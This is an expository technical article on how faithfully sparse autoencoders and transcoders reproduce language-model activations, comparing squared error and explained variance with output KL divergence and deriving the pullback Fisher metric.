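# Output-sensitive measures of interpretability fidelity compared with squared error

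## What does it mean for a sparse model of a network to be faithful?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes in terms people can understand. In much of this work on language models, researchers train a second, more legible network to replace part of the original, then study the substitute. Their findings apply to the original only if the two match, so every such project needs a measure of fidelity, meaning how closely the substitute matches the part it replaces. The usual measure is squared error, the squared distance between the values the original part produces and those the substitute produces. Output-sensitive measures instead weight each discrepancy by how much it changes the model's predictions.

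### From activations to predictions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a stack of layers to assign a probability to every token that could come next. At each layer and token position, the network holds a vector of $d$ numbers called the activation $x$. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which the successive activations at one position form the residual stream. Each layer adds its results to the vector it received instead of overwriting it. Within a layer, the attention block adds information from other positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block adds the result of transforming each position on its own.

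After the last layer, a matrix converts the activation into logits, one score $\ell_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into the next-token distribution, $p_i = e^{\ell_i} / \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$.

An activation in a middle layer affects the prediction only through the layers after it. Those layers can respond strongly to a small shift in one direction and hardly at all to a shift of the same size in another.

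### SAEs, transcoders and replacement models

Activations are hard to interpret directly. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

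A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the mixing. It takes in an activation and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder computes $m$ coefficients, with $m$ much larger than $d$, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The entries of $z$ are the SAE's latents, or features. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

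$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where the first term is squared error and the second pushes most latents to zero. Some designs drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest latents. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, for instance, use dictionaries of 32,768 latents for activations of 1,152 to 2,048 numbers and keep 128 latents per token. Sparsity and accuracy pull against each other, so in practice some reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, always remains.

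A transcoder takes an MLP's input and estimates its output. Its training loss has the same form as an SAE's, $\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where $\hat{y}$ is the estimate and $z$ is the vector of feature activations. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives an example of why this is useful. Suppose researchers have SAE features on both sides of an MLP. An experiment on one prompt may show that a feature for Polish last names, before the MLP, causes a feature after it to activate. The researchers still don't know whether the same link holds on other prompts, because they can't interpret the MLP in between. A transcoder replaces the MLP with an approximation they can interpret.

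A per-layer transcoder predicts one MLP's output from that MLP's input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders with 163,840 latents each. A cross-layer transcoder also takes one MLP's input, but it predicts contributions to the outputs of later MLPs as well as that MLP's own.

A replacement model is the original network with some or all of its layers swapped for sparse parts like these. Like the original, it takes in text and produces a next-token distribution. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic built one by replacing the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder. The sparse parts are trained to match MLP outputs, and the assembled model needs no training objective of its own.

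Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes a full replacement model, in which a transcoder's reconstruction replaces every MLP output, from a local one, which adds the reconstruction error back in. The local model reproduces the original prediction on the prompt it was built for however bad the transcoders are, so only the full model can be used to score their fidelity.

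None of these losses contains the model's predictions. End-to-end training, which puts the change in the output into the loss, is the exception.

### Distance between activations

Squared error for one token is $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$, and mean squared error averages it over tokens (often over the $d$ coordinates too). Its raw size means little, because activations differ in scale from layer to layer. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, evaluated public SAEs for Google's Gemma-2-2B model. Mean squared error rose from 0.14 at layer 0 to 3.52 at layer 17, a factor of 25, while a scale-free score, explained variance, fell only from 0.95 to 0.88. Hence two normalised forms:

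$$\text{normalised squared error} = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\|x\|_2^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

Here $i$ runs over tokens and $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. Explained variance is the stricter of the two when activations share a large common component, because an SAE gets no credit for reproducing the mean. For example, Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAEs, lists *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* with average vector lengths of 149 before reconstruction and 138 after, and a cosine similarity of 0.92. These figures imply a squared error of roughly 15% of the squared length, but the explained variance is 0.75, which means 25% of the variance is unexplained.

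Published values of explained variance may also not be directly comparable. For an SAE at the same layer of the same model, Gupte and colleagues list the same mean squared error (1.54) and cosine similarity but a different explained variance (0.875), most likely because they used a different formula.

On a fixed set of activations, the denominator of explained variance is constant, so explained variance ranks SAEs exactly as mean squared error does. Both measures ignore the direction of an error, so they give it the same weight whether later layers amplify it or cancel it.

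### The substitution test

The direct way to find out what an error does is to put it into the network. Researchers run the model on some text and record the next-token distribution $p$ at each position. They run it again, replace the activation $x$ with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ at the chosen layer, let the remaining layers proceed as usual, and record the new distribution $q$. The output KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence) compares the two:

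$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For tokens drawn from the original model's distribution, the substitution multiplies the probability by $e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ on average (geometric mean). A divergence of 0.2 nats gives a factor of 0.82.

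People also use the test to measure cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on. It is the average of $-\log$ of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A substitution can raise that probability at one position and lower it at another, so the changes partly cancel in the average. KL divergence avoids this cancellation because it is never negative at any position.

Both quantities usually appear in normalised form, as a fraction of the damage from a crude baseline. The common baseline is zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero:

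$$\text{cross-entropy recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{orig}}}, \qquad \text{KL score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_{\text{SAE}})}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_{\text{zero}})}$$

The $H$ terms are cross-entropies with the activation zeroed, reconstructed and untouched. A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and zero ablation scores 0.

These scores make reconstructions look better than they are. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the network has computed so far, so the denominator is very large. If zeroing raises the loss by 10 nats, a reconstruction that raises it by 0.2 nats scores $1 - 0.2/10 = 0.98$, which seems nearly perfect.

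| Output KL divergence (nats) | KL score, if zeroing costs 10 nats | Typical factor on a token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A reconstruction that cuts the probability of the original model's typical choices to about a third still scores 0.90. A divergence of 10 nats under ablation is realistic. For the SAE above, Neuronpedia lists 10.06 nats under ablation and 0.10 with the reconstruction, for a KL score of 0.99. Cross-entropy rises from 2.94 to 3.05 with the SAE in place and to 12.44 under ablation.

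One way to judge a loss increase of a tenth or a fifth of a nat is to estimate how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) proposes this measure in place of the zero-ablation baseline, because very poor explanations can score high on that baseline. With a 16-million-latent SAE substituted into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. By this measure, a substitution can leave a working language model and still lose most of the improvement gained from the last 90% of pretraining compute.

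The compression also hides differences between SAEs. Across layers 0 to 17 of the unpruned Gemma model, the KL scores that Gupte and colleagues report run from 0.997 down to 0.986. The shortfall from a perfect score grows fourfold over that range, but the score itself changes by only 0.011.

### The scores people report

Such numbers usually come from SAEBench, an evaluation suite that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) calls the de facto standard. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) groups the suite's eight metrics under concept detection, interpretability, reconstruction and feature disentanglement. The main reconstruction metric is cross-entropy recovered, with a zero-ablation baseline. The code also computes KL divergence, as one of several "additional convenient metrics".

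Ognev and colleagues report all three kinds of score side by side. These are their results for one ordinary SAE per model, on four language models of one to two billion parameters:

| Model | Explained variance | Cross-entropy recovered | Output KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.838 | 0.974 | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.807 | 0.937 | 0.399 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.812 | 0.971 | 0.262 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.868 | 0.970 | 0.246 |

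Their baseline is the mean activation instead of zero, so the middle column is not comparable with SAEBench's. The Llama and OLMo SAEs have almost the same explained variance, but the Llama SAE does 50% more damage, measured in nats. Gemma's SAE has the highest explained variance, but Qwen's has the lowest divergence. Comparisons across different networks are weak evidence, but the columns clearly do not all measure the same thing.

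In another experiment from the same work, Ognev and colleagues encoded text with one model and decoded it into another's activations. Cross-entropy recovered dropped by only about 0.015 relative to the model's own encoding, but the KL divergence roughly doubled, from 0.27–0.32 to 0.45–0.65 nats. The effect of the swap would have seemed negligible from the recovery score alone.

Squared error's one real advantage over metrics meant to measure interpretability is its steadiness. Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs, took 28 checkpoints of each, and found that no interpretability metric separated them as cleanly as mean squared error did. But Chanin also points out that a steady metric can measure the wrong thing. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionaries, reconstruct slightly worse than rival designs but separate concepts much better. They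 regard good reconstruction at a given sparsity as "necessary but not sufficient".

### Three meanings of "faithful"

A sparse model can be faithful to a network in at least three senses. Activation fidelity means that the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is close to the original activation $x$. Output fidelity means that the network's predictions barely change when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$. Computational fidelity means that the sparse model reaches its result through the same intermediate steps as the original network.

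Researchers use "faithful" in different senses. Karvonen and colleagues use it to describe how well an SAE preserves the model's behaviour, which is output fidelity. Zhang and Wang (*Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, 2026) call an explanation faithful when it is "accurately reflecting internal computation", and treat reconstruction accuracy only as a proxy for whether the dictionary covers everything it should.

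Activation fidelity and output fidelity differ whenever the later layers are more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others. A small error in a sensitive direction can harm the predictions far more than a large error in a direction those layers barely use.

A sparse model can match a network's outputs without matching its computation. For example, a network might get from a city to its country, and then from the country to its currency. A stand-in that goes straight from city to currency makes the same predictions on every ordinary prompt, so it gets a perfect score on a substitution test. The difference shows only when someone overwrites the country partway through, which changes the original's answer but not the stand-in's. Karvonen and colleagues give a more extreme case, an SAE with an unlimited dictionary and one active latent per token, which could reconstruct every activation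 perfectly without explaining anything. Gupte and colleagues warn that an aggregate score of 0.99 is possible even when 5% of the latents behave incorrectly, provided the others compensate.

Squared error and explained variance measure activation fidelity. Output KL divergence measures output fidelity, but it requires running the rest of the network for every substitution. The pullback Fisher metric, a distance between activations that weights each direction by its effect on the predictions, is meant to approximate output fidelity from the activations themselves. The benefit of replacing squared error with either of these depends on how often activation fidelity is a poor guide to output fidelity, how well and how efficiently the weighted distance approximates output fidelity, and how much of computational fidelity none of these measures captures.

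## How badly does squared error misjudge the damage an error does?

If squared error were a good guide to output fidelity, two errors of the same length would damage the predictions about equally. Researchers can test this by holding the length fixed, varying the direction, and measuring the output KL divergence.

### The equal-distance test

Wes Gurnee ran the best-known version in 2024 on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers. For each token, Gurnee measured the distance between the activation and its SAE reconstruction, then picked a random point at the same distance from the activation, so that both had the same squared error. Gurnee then replaced the activation with each in turn, one layer at a time, over about 2 million tokens.

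In the residual stream, the reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL divergence of the random points, depending on the layer, and the increase in cross-entropy differed by a similar ratio. The whole distribution of KL values moved upwards, so a few extreme tokens don't explain the difference. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention blocks, the KL ratio was smaller, at 0.9 to 1.7.

One possible cause was shrinkage. SAEs trained with a penalty on the size of their latents tend to produce vectors that are too short. To test this, Gurnee kept the original activation's direction and changed only its length to match the reconstruction's, which produced almost no KL divergence. Stretching the reconstruction back to the original length slightly increased its divergence, so the harm came from the direction of the error.

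The SAE's errors at neighbouring tokens may reinforce each other, while random errors are independent, but this can't explain the whole gap. When Gurnee replaced the activation at a single position, the reconstruction's divergence there was still more than twice the random point's. Gurnee also drew 500 random points for individual tokens and found that many reconstructions did about as much harm as a typical random point, while many others did far more.

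Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, and that reducing squared error further might not make them more faithful. But Gurnee also listed a less alarming explanation, that random points might be the wrong comparison.

### Which random error is a fair comparison?

A random direction spreads its length evenly over all of the activation's dimensions (768 in GPT-2 small), but real activations vary more in some directions than in others. In Gurnee's example, most activations in a 1,000-dimensional space lie in 500 dimensions, and the other 500 have little effect on the model's output. About half of a random error's squared length then falls in dimensions that have little effect. An SAE error of the same size that lies within the occupied half would do about twice the damage, even if nothing else about it were unusual.

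A simple formula shows why the baseline matters so much. Let $\epsilon$ be the length of an error and $v_i$ the share of its squared length that lies along direction $i$. Let $s_i$ be the sensitivity of the output to that direction. For small errors, and a suitable choice of directions,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \epsilon^2 \sum_i s_i v_i .$$

Squared error is just $\epsilon^2$, so it ignores the error's direction. An isotropic error has no preferred direction, so $v_i = 1/d$ and its effect depends on the average sensitivity across all directions. An SAE's error may favor directions that are more or less sensitive than average. Comparing an SAE with isotropic noise therefore mixes up how the SAE fails with how activations vary across directions.

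Lee and Heimersheim (2024) separated them with more realistic baselines in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They generated random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and used the difference between two such vectors as the error direction. They also tried the difference between two real activations taken from elsewhere in the text.

Neither direction involves the activation under test. This matters because an earlier baseline moved from the original activation towards another one, which subtracts part of the original and so partly deletes what the model had computed at that position. Lee and Heimersheim found that such directions change the output more, at the same length, than directions without the subtraction. A baseline that includes it would make SAE errors look mild by comparison.

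They reproduced Gurnee's result against isotropic noise, but most of the excess disappeared against the new baselines. At layer 6, SAEs across a range of sparsity levels had nearly the same KL divergence as the covariance-matched noise. The match varied considerably at other layers, and they did not explain why. All of these results come from one small model.

So SAE errors are probably not unusually harmful compared with other errors that resemble real variation in activations. But squared error still misses differences in damage, because isotropic and covariance-matched noise of equal length affect the output differently even without an SAE. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found the model more sensitive to perturbations towards model-generated activations than to perturbations in random directions.

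Lee and Heimersheim also scaled SAE errors to a common length and found that the errors of sparser SAEs did more damage. SAEs trained end-to-end behaved very differently from ordinary ones. Their error directions had little effect up to a length of about 50, after which the effect rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

### The dark matter of SAEs

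If SAE errors are systematic, they should be predictable. Engels, Smith and Tegmark tried to predict them in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), using public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models. "Dark matter" is their name for the variance that SAEs leave unexplained.

A linear map from the activation to the SAE's error, fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on about 97,000 others, explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. A simpler linear probe explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Shrinkage accounts for only part of this predictability, because the predicted error had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation.

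The linear map splits each error into a linear part, which it predicts, and a nonlinear remainder. In the middle layers, at a fixed sparsity, the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. If that trend continues, larger dictionaries will never remove the error entirely, so researchers will always need a way to judge how much the remainder matters.

To measure the damage from each part, Engels and colleagues then added either the linear or the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, ran the rest of the network, and recorded how much of the SAE's extra cross-entropy went away. If damage depends only on size, each part's share of the extra cross-entropy should equal its share of the error. They found roughly this, though the linear part may have had a slightly larger effect.

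This supports squared error, but the test is coarse because each part mixes many directions. If both parts contain similar proportions of sensitive and insensitive directions, their effects will be proportional to their sizes even though individual directions differ widely in sensitivity.

### When explained variance and output loss disagree

The most extreme failures come from massive activations, which are enormous values that appear in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often the first in a text. They can put almost all of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured its share $w_1$ in the middle layers of ten language models and found values from 70% to 99.9%. Their SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, which means that

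$$\text{total unexplained fraction} \approx (1 - w_1) \times \text{unexplained fraction outside PC1}.$$

For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised cross-entropy by 0.115 nats. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards, the increase fell to 0.065 nats, a 44% reduction, while explained variance rose by less than 0.02 percentage points.

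In that comparison explained variance at least moved in the right direction. It failed to do so when they tried whitening, which rescales the activations before training so that every principal direction has roughly the same variance. They undid the rescaling before scoring. The table gives their results for a standard SAE and a whitened one, averaged over three training runs:

| Model | Unexplained variance, total | Unexplained variance outside PC1 | Cross-entropy with SAE (nats) |
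|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.43% → 0.49% | 13.7% → 13.4% | 4.114 → 4.136 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91% → 0.95% | 22.1% → 21.8% | 3.196 → 3.202 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.040% → 0.096% | 32.3% → 19.6% | 2.505 → 2.465 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.40% → 4.91% | 19.8% → 20.0% | 3.042 → 3.041 |

On Qwen, whitening multiplied the total squared error by 2.4 but lowered the loss. Squared error outside PC1 ranks the whitened and unwhitened SAEs correctly on Qwen but not on GPT-2 or Pythia, where the whitened SAEs reconstruct that part slightly better but the predictions get slightly worse. The loss differences on GPT-2 and Pythia are small, at 0.02 and 0.007 nats, so they are weaker evidence than the Qwen result.

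PC1 does matter to the network, because massive activations draw attention to their tokens and later layers depend on this. When Delisle and Tan left the tokens with massive activations out of the training data for GPT-2, substituting the resulting SAE gave a cross-entropy of 5.32 nats, against 4.11 for the standard one. A dictionary therefore has to reconstruct PC1 accurately, but nearly every dictionary trained on all the tokens does, so the credit for it hardly separates good dictionaries from bad ones.

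The problem is also milder in many published SAEs, because their developers normalise activations or leave out extreme ones. In the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, the median unexplained fraction is only 2% to 5% higher outside PC1 than overall, but in the newer Gemma Scope 2 it is about twice as high.

These results also complicate the baseline dispute, because noise matched to the covariance of real activations could look very different depending on which tokens went into the estimate. In GPT-2's middle layer, the first principal component holds 97% of the variance when each text's first token is included and 4% when it is excluded.

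A small 2026 study of the Pythia models, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, shows how the denominator of explained variance can mislead in comparisons between networks. It compares SAEs for models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. At a middle layer, with 8 active latents per token, explained variance was 0.81 for the smaller model and 0.96 for the larger one. Yet substituting the SAE's reconstructions raised the smaller model's loss by 66% and the larger model's by 76%. The larger model had both the higher explained variance and the larger increase in loss at all six sparsity levels.

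The larger model's squared error was almost four times the smaller model's, but its activations had 18 times the variance, so the ratio of squared error to variance improved. The length of the error relative to the activation got worse, from 0.51 to 0.58, as did the loss. Dividing by variance therefore caused the wrong order, and a different normalisation of the same error would have given the right one.

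The study is too small to support a claim about what happens as models grow. It used one SAE per condition, each trained on only 10 million tokens, and the confidence intervals for the two models' losses overlap at 8 active latents. Many latents in the larger dictionaries never activated, which suggests undertraining. With 100 million training tokens and 32 active latents, the order reversed, and substitution raised the loss by 10% in the smaller model and 8% in the larger. Nobody repeated the comparison with enough training for both models at 8 active latents, where the original gap was widest.

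Squared error and KL divergence can also rank SAE designs on the same network differently. *ScopeSAE* (2026) compares five designs at 64 active latents. The TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents, has a lower normalised squared error than RouteSAE (0.13 against 0.17) but a higher KL divergence (109 against 83, on the paper's scale). The other three designs are much worse on both measures, so squared error separates the good designs from the bad ones but ranks the top two in the wrong order.

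In principle, two SAEs with the same squared error can differ a lot in how much damage their errors do. Deshpande (2026) proved in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs with equal squared error and equal sparsity can still differ in which information a simple linear predictor can recover from their reconstructions. For example, in two dimensions, one reconstruction might get the first coordinate slightly wrong while the other gets the second coordinate wrong by the same amount. Their squared errors are equal, but each is better for predictions that depend on the coordinate it gets right.

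In practice, squared error can miss little of the average difference in damage between similar SAEs. Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, adding a loss term to one SAE in each pair to preserve linearly recoverable information. Squared error within each pair differed by at most 0.31%, and the SAEs with the extra term had 1% to 2.6% lower output KL divergence on ordinary text. Despite their lower average KL divergence, these SAEs did worse on a task that requires the model to pick the right name to complete a sentence, by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points of accuracy.

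Some developers have already changed what they report. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the change in language-model loss as its main score and explained variance as a secondary one.

### Variance and sensitivity

A sparse dictionary can't represent everything, so training leaves some directions out. Leaving out direction $i$ adds its variance $\lambda_i$ to the squared error, but the damage to the predictions is closer to $s_i\lambda_i$. Training on squared error therefore allocates capacity to high-variance directions whether or not later layers use them. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) says this ignores the model's "actual predictive priorities".

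Suppose an activation has only two directions and the dictionary can keep one. Direction A has variance 100 and sensitivity 0.001, and direction B has variance 1 and sensitivity 1. Keeping A explains 99% of the variance, but losing B does 1 unit of damage to the predictions. Keeping B explains only 1% of the variance, but losing A does just 0.1 units of damage. Minimizing squared error therefore means keeping A, which does ten times as much damage as keeping B.

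Squared error is usually less misleading than this in real networks. Covariance-matched noise changes GPT-2's output more than isotropic noise does, which suggests that later layers tend to respond to the directions in which activations vary most. This would explain why squared error often works as a rough guide. It fails when a direction's variance doesn't match its effect on the output, for example when one direction has a thousand times more variance than all the others combined.

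Whitening, which treats all directions equally, is therefore no substitute for weighting directions by their effect. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs with and without whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Whitening lowered both explained variance and the cross-entropy score, so in this case both measures ranked the whitened SAEs below the unwhitened ones. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitened SAEs may spend capacity on directions that contain only noise.

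The measures differed much more in the size of the change. For TopK SAEs, the unexplained variance rose by about a quarter (from 0.163 to 0.206), but the shortfall from a perfect cross-entropy score roughly tripled (from 0.010 to 0.032).

Squared error is most reliable when only the size of the dictionary changes. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that, at a fixed sparsity, squared error has a clean power-law relationship with both KL divergence and the increase in cross-entropy. Squared error should therefore correctly rank a small and a large dictionary of the same design for the same activations.

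The relationship between squared error and damage to the predictions weakens when the SAE's design changes. At the same squared error, TopK SAEs damaged the predictions less than SAEs with other activation functions. The relationship also broke down when the researchers trained an SAE with a set number of active latents and allowed more at test time. Squared error got much worse, but the damage to the predictions was smaller.

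Agreement between reconstruction scores doesn't show whether squared error reflects an error's effect on the output. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* justifies reporting squared error alone partly because it ranks SAEs almost exactly as explained variance and cosine similarity do, with absolute rank correlations of at least 0.97. But all three scores only compare the original activations with the reconstructed ones, so they can agree perfectly and still be wrong about the effect on the output.

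## What is a Fisher-weighted or pullback distance?

Squared error misleads when later layers respond more strongly to some directions than to others. The formula $D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \epsilon^2 \sum_i s_i v_i$ represents these differences with the sensitivities $s_i$, which can be computed from the network's weights without fitting to data. Every activation has a matrix $G$ such that a small error $e$ causes an output KL divergence of about $\tfrac12 e^\top G e$. The quantity $e^\top G e$ is the Fisher-weighted squared error, which equals ordinary squared error when $G$ is the identity matrix. The pullback distance is the square root of $e^\top G e$.

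### From KL divergence to a matrix

The derivation starts at the end of the network, where the final activation becomes a set of probabilities, and then works back to an earlier layer. Let $h$ be the final activation and $w_i$ the row for token $i$ in the unembedding matrix, which converts $h$ into logits. Then $\ell_i = w_i^\top h$, and the softmax gives

$$\log p_i = w_i^\top h - A(h), \qquad A(h) = \log \sum_j e^{w_j^\top h}.$$

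The function $A$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose an error moves the final activation from $h$ to $h + \Delta$ and the prediction from $p$ to $q$. Averaging $\log p_i - \log q_i$ over tokens drawn from $p$ gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = A(h + \Delta) - A(h) - \bar{w}^\top \Delta, \qquad \bar{w} = \sum_i p_i w_i.$$

This is exact. The vector $\bar{w}$ is the average unembedding row, weighted by the model's current prediction.

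Differentiating $A$ gives $\nabla A(h) = \bar{w}$, so $\bar{w}^\top \Delta$ is the first-order change in $A$. The KL divergence is therefore the change in $A$ minus its first-order part. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) build on this identity in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. It makes KL a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function and its tangent. KL's first-order term also vanishes for a more general reason. KL is zero at $\Delta = 0$ and never negative, so it has a minimum there, where its slope is zero.

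The leading term is then the second-order one. Differentiating $A$ again gives

$$H = \sum_i p_i (w_i - \bar{w})(w_i - \bar{w})^\top, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12 \Delta^\top H \Delta.$$

$H$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows when tokens come from the model's current prediction.

To reach an earlier layer, write the remaining layers as a function $h = f(x)$, and let $J$ be its Jacobian at $x$. Substituting $\hat{x}$ for $x$ moves the activation by $e = \hat{x} - x$, which moves the final activation by $\Delta \approx Je$. Hence

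$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12 (Je)^\top H (Je) = \tfrac12 e^\top G e, \qquad G = J^\top H J.$$

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives this matrix for steering and calls it the pullback Fisher metric. "Pullback" means that the metric measures a movement in one space by the movement it causes in another.

The approximation $\Delta \approx Je$ treats the later layers as linear, so it omits a term of order $\|e\|^2$ that their curvature adds to $\Delta$. Because the expansion of the KL divergence has no first-order term in $\Delta$, this omission affects the divergence only at third order in $\|e\|$ and higher.

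$G$ is also the Fisher information matrix of the prediction with respect to the activation. Fisher information is the average of $(\nabla \log p_i)(\nabla \log p_i)^\top$ over tokens drawn from $p$. The gradient is $J^\top(w_i - \bar{w})$, so the average is $J^\top H J$. People usually compute Fisher information with respect to a model's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the activation is treated as the parameter.

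The eigenvectors of $G$ are the "suitable choice of directions" in the formula with $s_i$ and $v_i$, and each $s_i$ is half the corresponding eigenvalue. If errors have mean zero and covariance matrix $C$, their average predicted KL divergence is $\tfrac12 \mathrm{tr}(GC)$. This is why isotropic and covariance-matched noise of the same length can do different amounts of damage.

### A two-token example

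Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B, and the model gives A a probability of 0.9. The activation has two coordinates. The logit difference $\ell_A - \ell_B$ rises by 2 for each unit of coordinate 1 and by 0.2 for each unit of coordinate 2. With two tokens, the formula reduces to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\, p_A\, p_B\, (\text{change in logit difference})^2, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.036 \\ 0.036 & 0.0036 \end{pmatrix}.$$

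An error of 0.5 along coordinate 1 changes the logit difference by 1, so the predicted divergence is $\tfrac12 \times 0.09 \times 1 = 0.045$ nats. The same error along coordinate 2 changes the logit difference by only 0.1, so the predicted divergence is 0.00045 nats, one hundredth as large, even though both errors have a squared length of 0.25.

The exact divergence depends on the sign of the error:

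| Error | Squared error | Predicted KL (nats) | Exact KL, towards A | Exact KL, towards B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 along coordinate 2 | 0.25 | 0.00045 | 0.00044 | 0.00046 |
| 0.5 along coordinate 1 | 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.059 |
| 2 along coordinate 1 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 1.45 |

The formula gives the same value for an error and its opposite, because $e^\top G e$ is the same for $e$ and $-e$. The sign matters, though, because the sensitivity changes as the prediction moves. The factor $p_A p_B$ starts at 0.09, shrinks as A becomes more certain and grows as the two tokens approach even odds, so pushing the prediction towards B changes the output more than pushing it towards A. This hardly matters for the smallest error, but for an error of 2 the formula gives more than double the true value towards A and half of it towards B.

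The off-diagonal entries of $G$ matter too. An error of $(0.5, -5)$ has a squared length of 25.25, about a hundred times that of either error of 0.5, but it leaves the prediction unchanged because its two parts change the logit difference by $+1$ and $-1$. Separate weights for the two coordinates could not reproduce this, because each part would change the prediction on its own, so both weights would have to be positive and the measured error could not be zero.

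### What the quadratic form measures

With a full vocabulary, an error changes all the logits at once. To first order the logit of token $i$ changes by $\delta_i = w_i^\top J e$, and multiplying out $e^\top G e$ gives

$$e^\top G e = \sum_i p_i (\delta_i - \bar{\delta})^2, \qquad \bar{\delta} = \sum_i p_i \delta_i.$$

This is the variance of the logit change under the model's predicted distribution, so the predicted KL divergence is half that variance. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain which logit changes don't affect the output. Adding the same number to every logit has zero variance and leaves the softmax output unchanged.

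The variance also depends on the probability of the token whose logit is wrong. If an error raises only one logit, by 1, the variance is $p_i(1 - p_i)$. The predicted divergence is 0.125 nats for a token with a probability of 0.5 and 0.0005 nats for one with a probability of 0.001. Park and colleagues make a related criticism of methods that use only logit differences, since the same difference can correspond to very different changes in probability.

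$G$ has a second identity, as a generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which optimisation researchers use as a stand-in for the second derivatives of a loss. Consider the loss $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$ for some target distribution $q$, as a function of the activation. Its full matrix of second derivatives is

$$J^\top H J + \sum_a (p_a - q_a)\, \nabla^2 \ell_a(x).$$

The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ keeps the first term and drops the second, which contains the curvature of the later layers. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* that the dropped term is at most proportional to the square root of the loss. In a substitution test, the target is the model's own original prediction, so $q = p$ at the starting point. The second term is therefore zero at that point, and $G$ is exactly the matrix of second derivatives.

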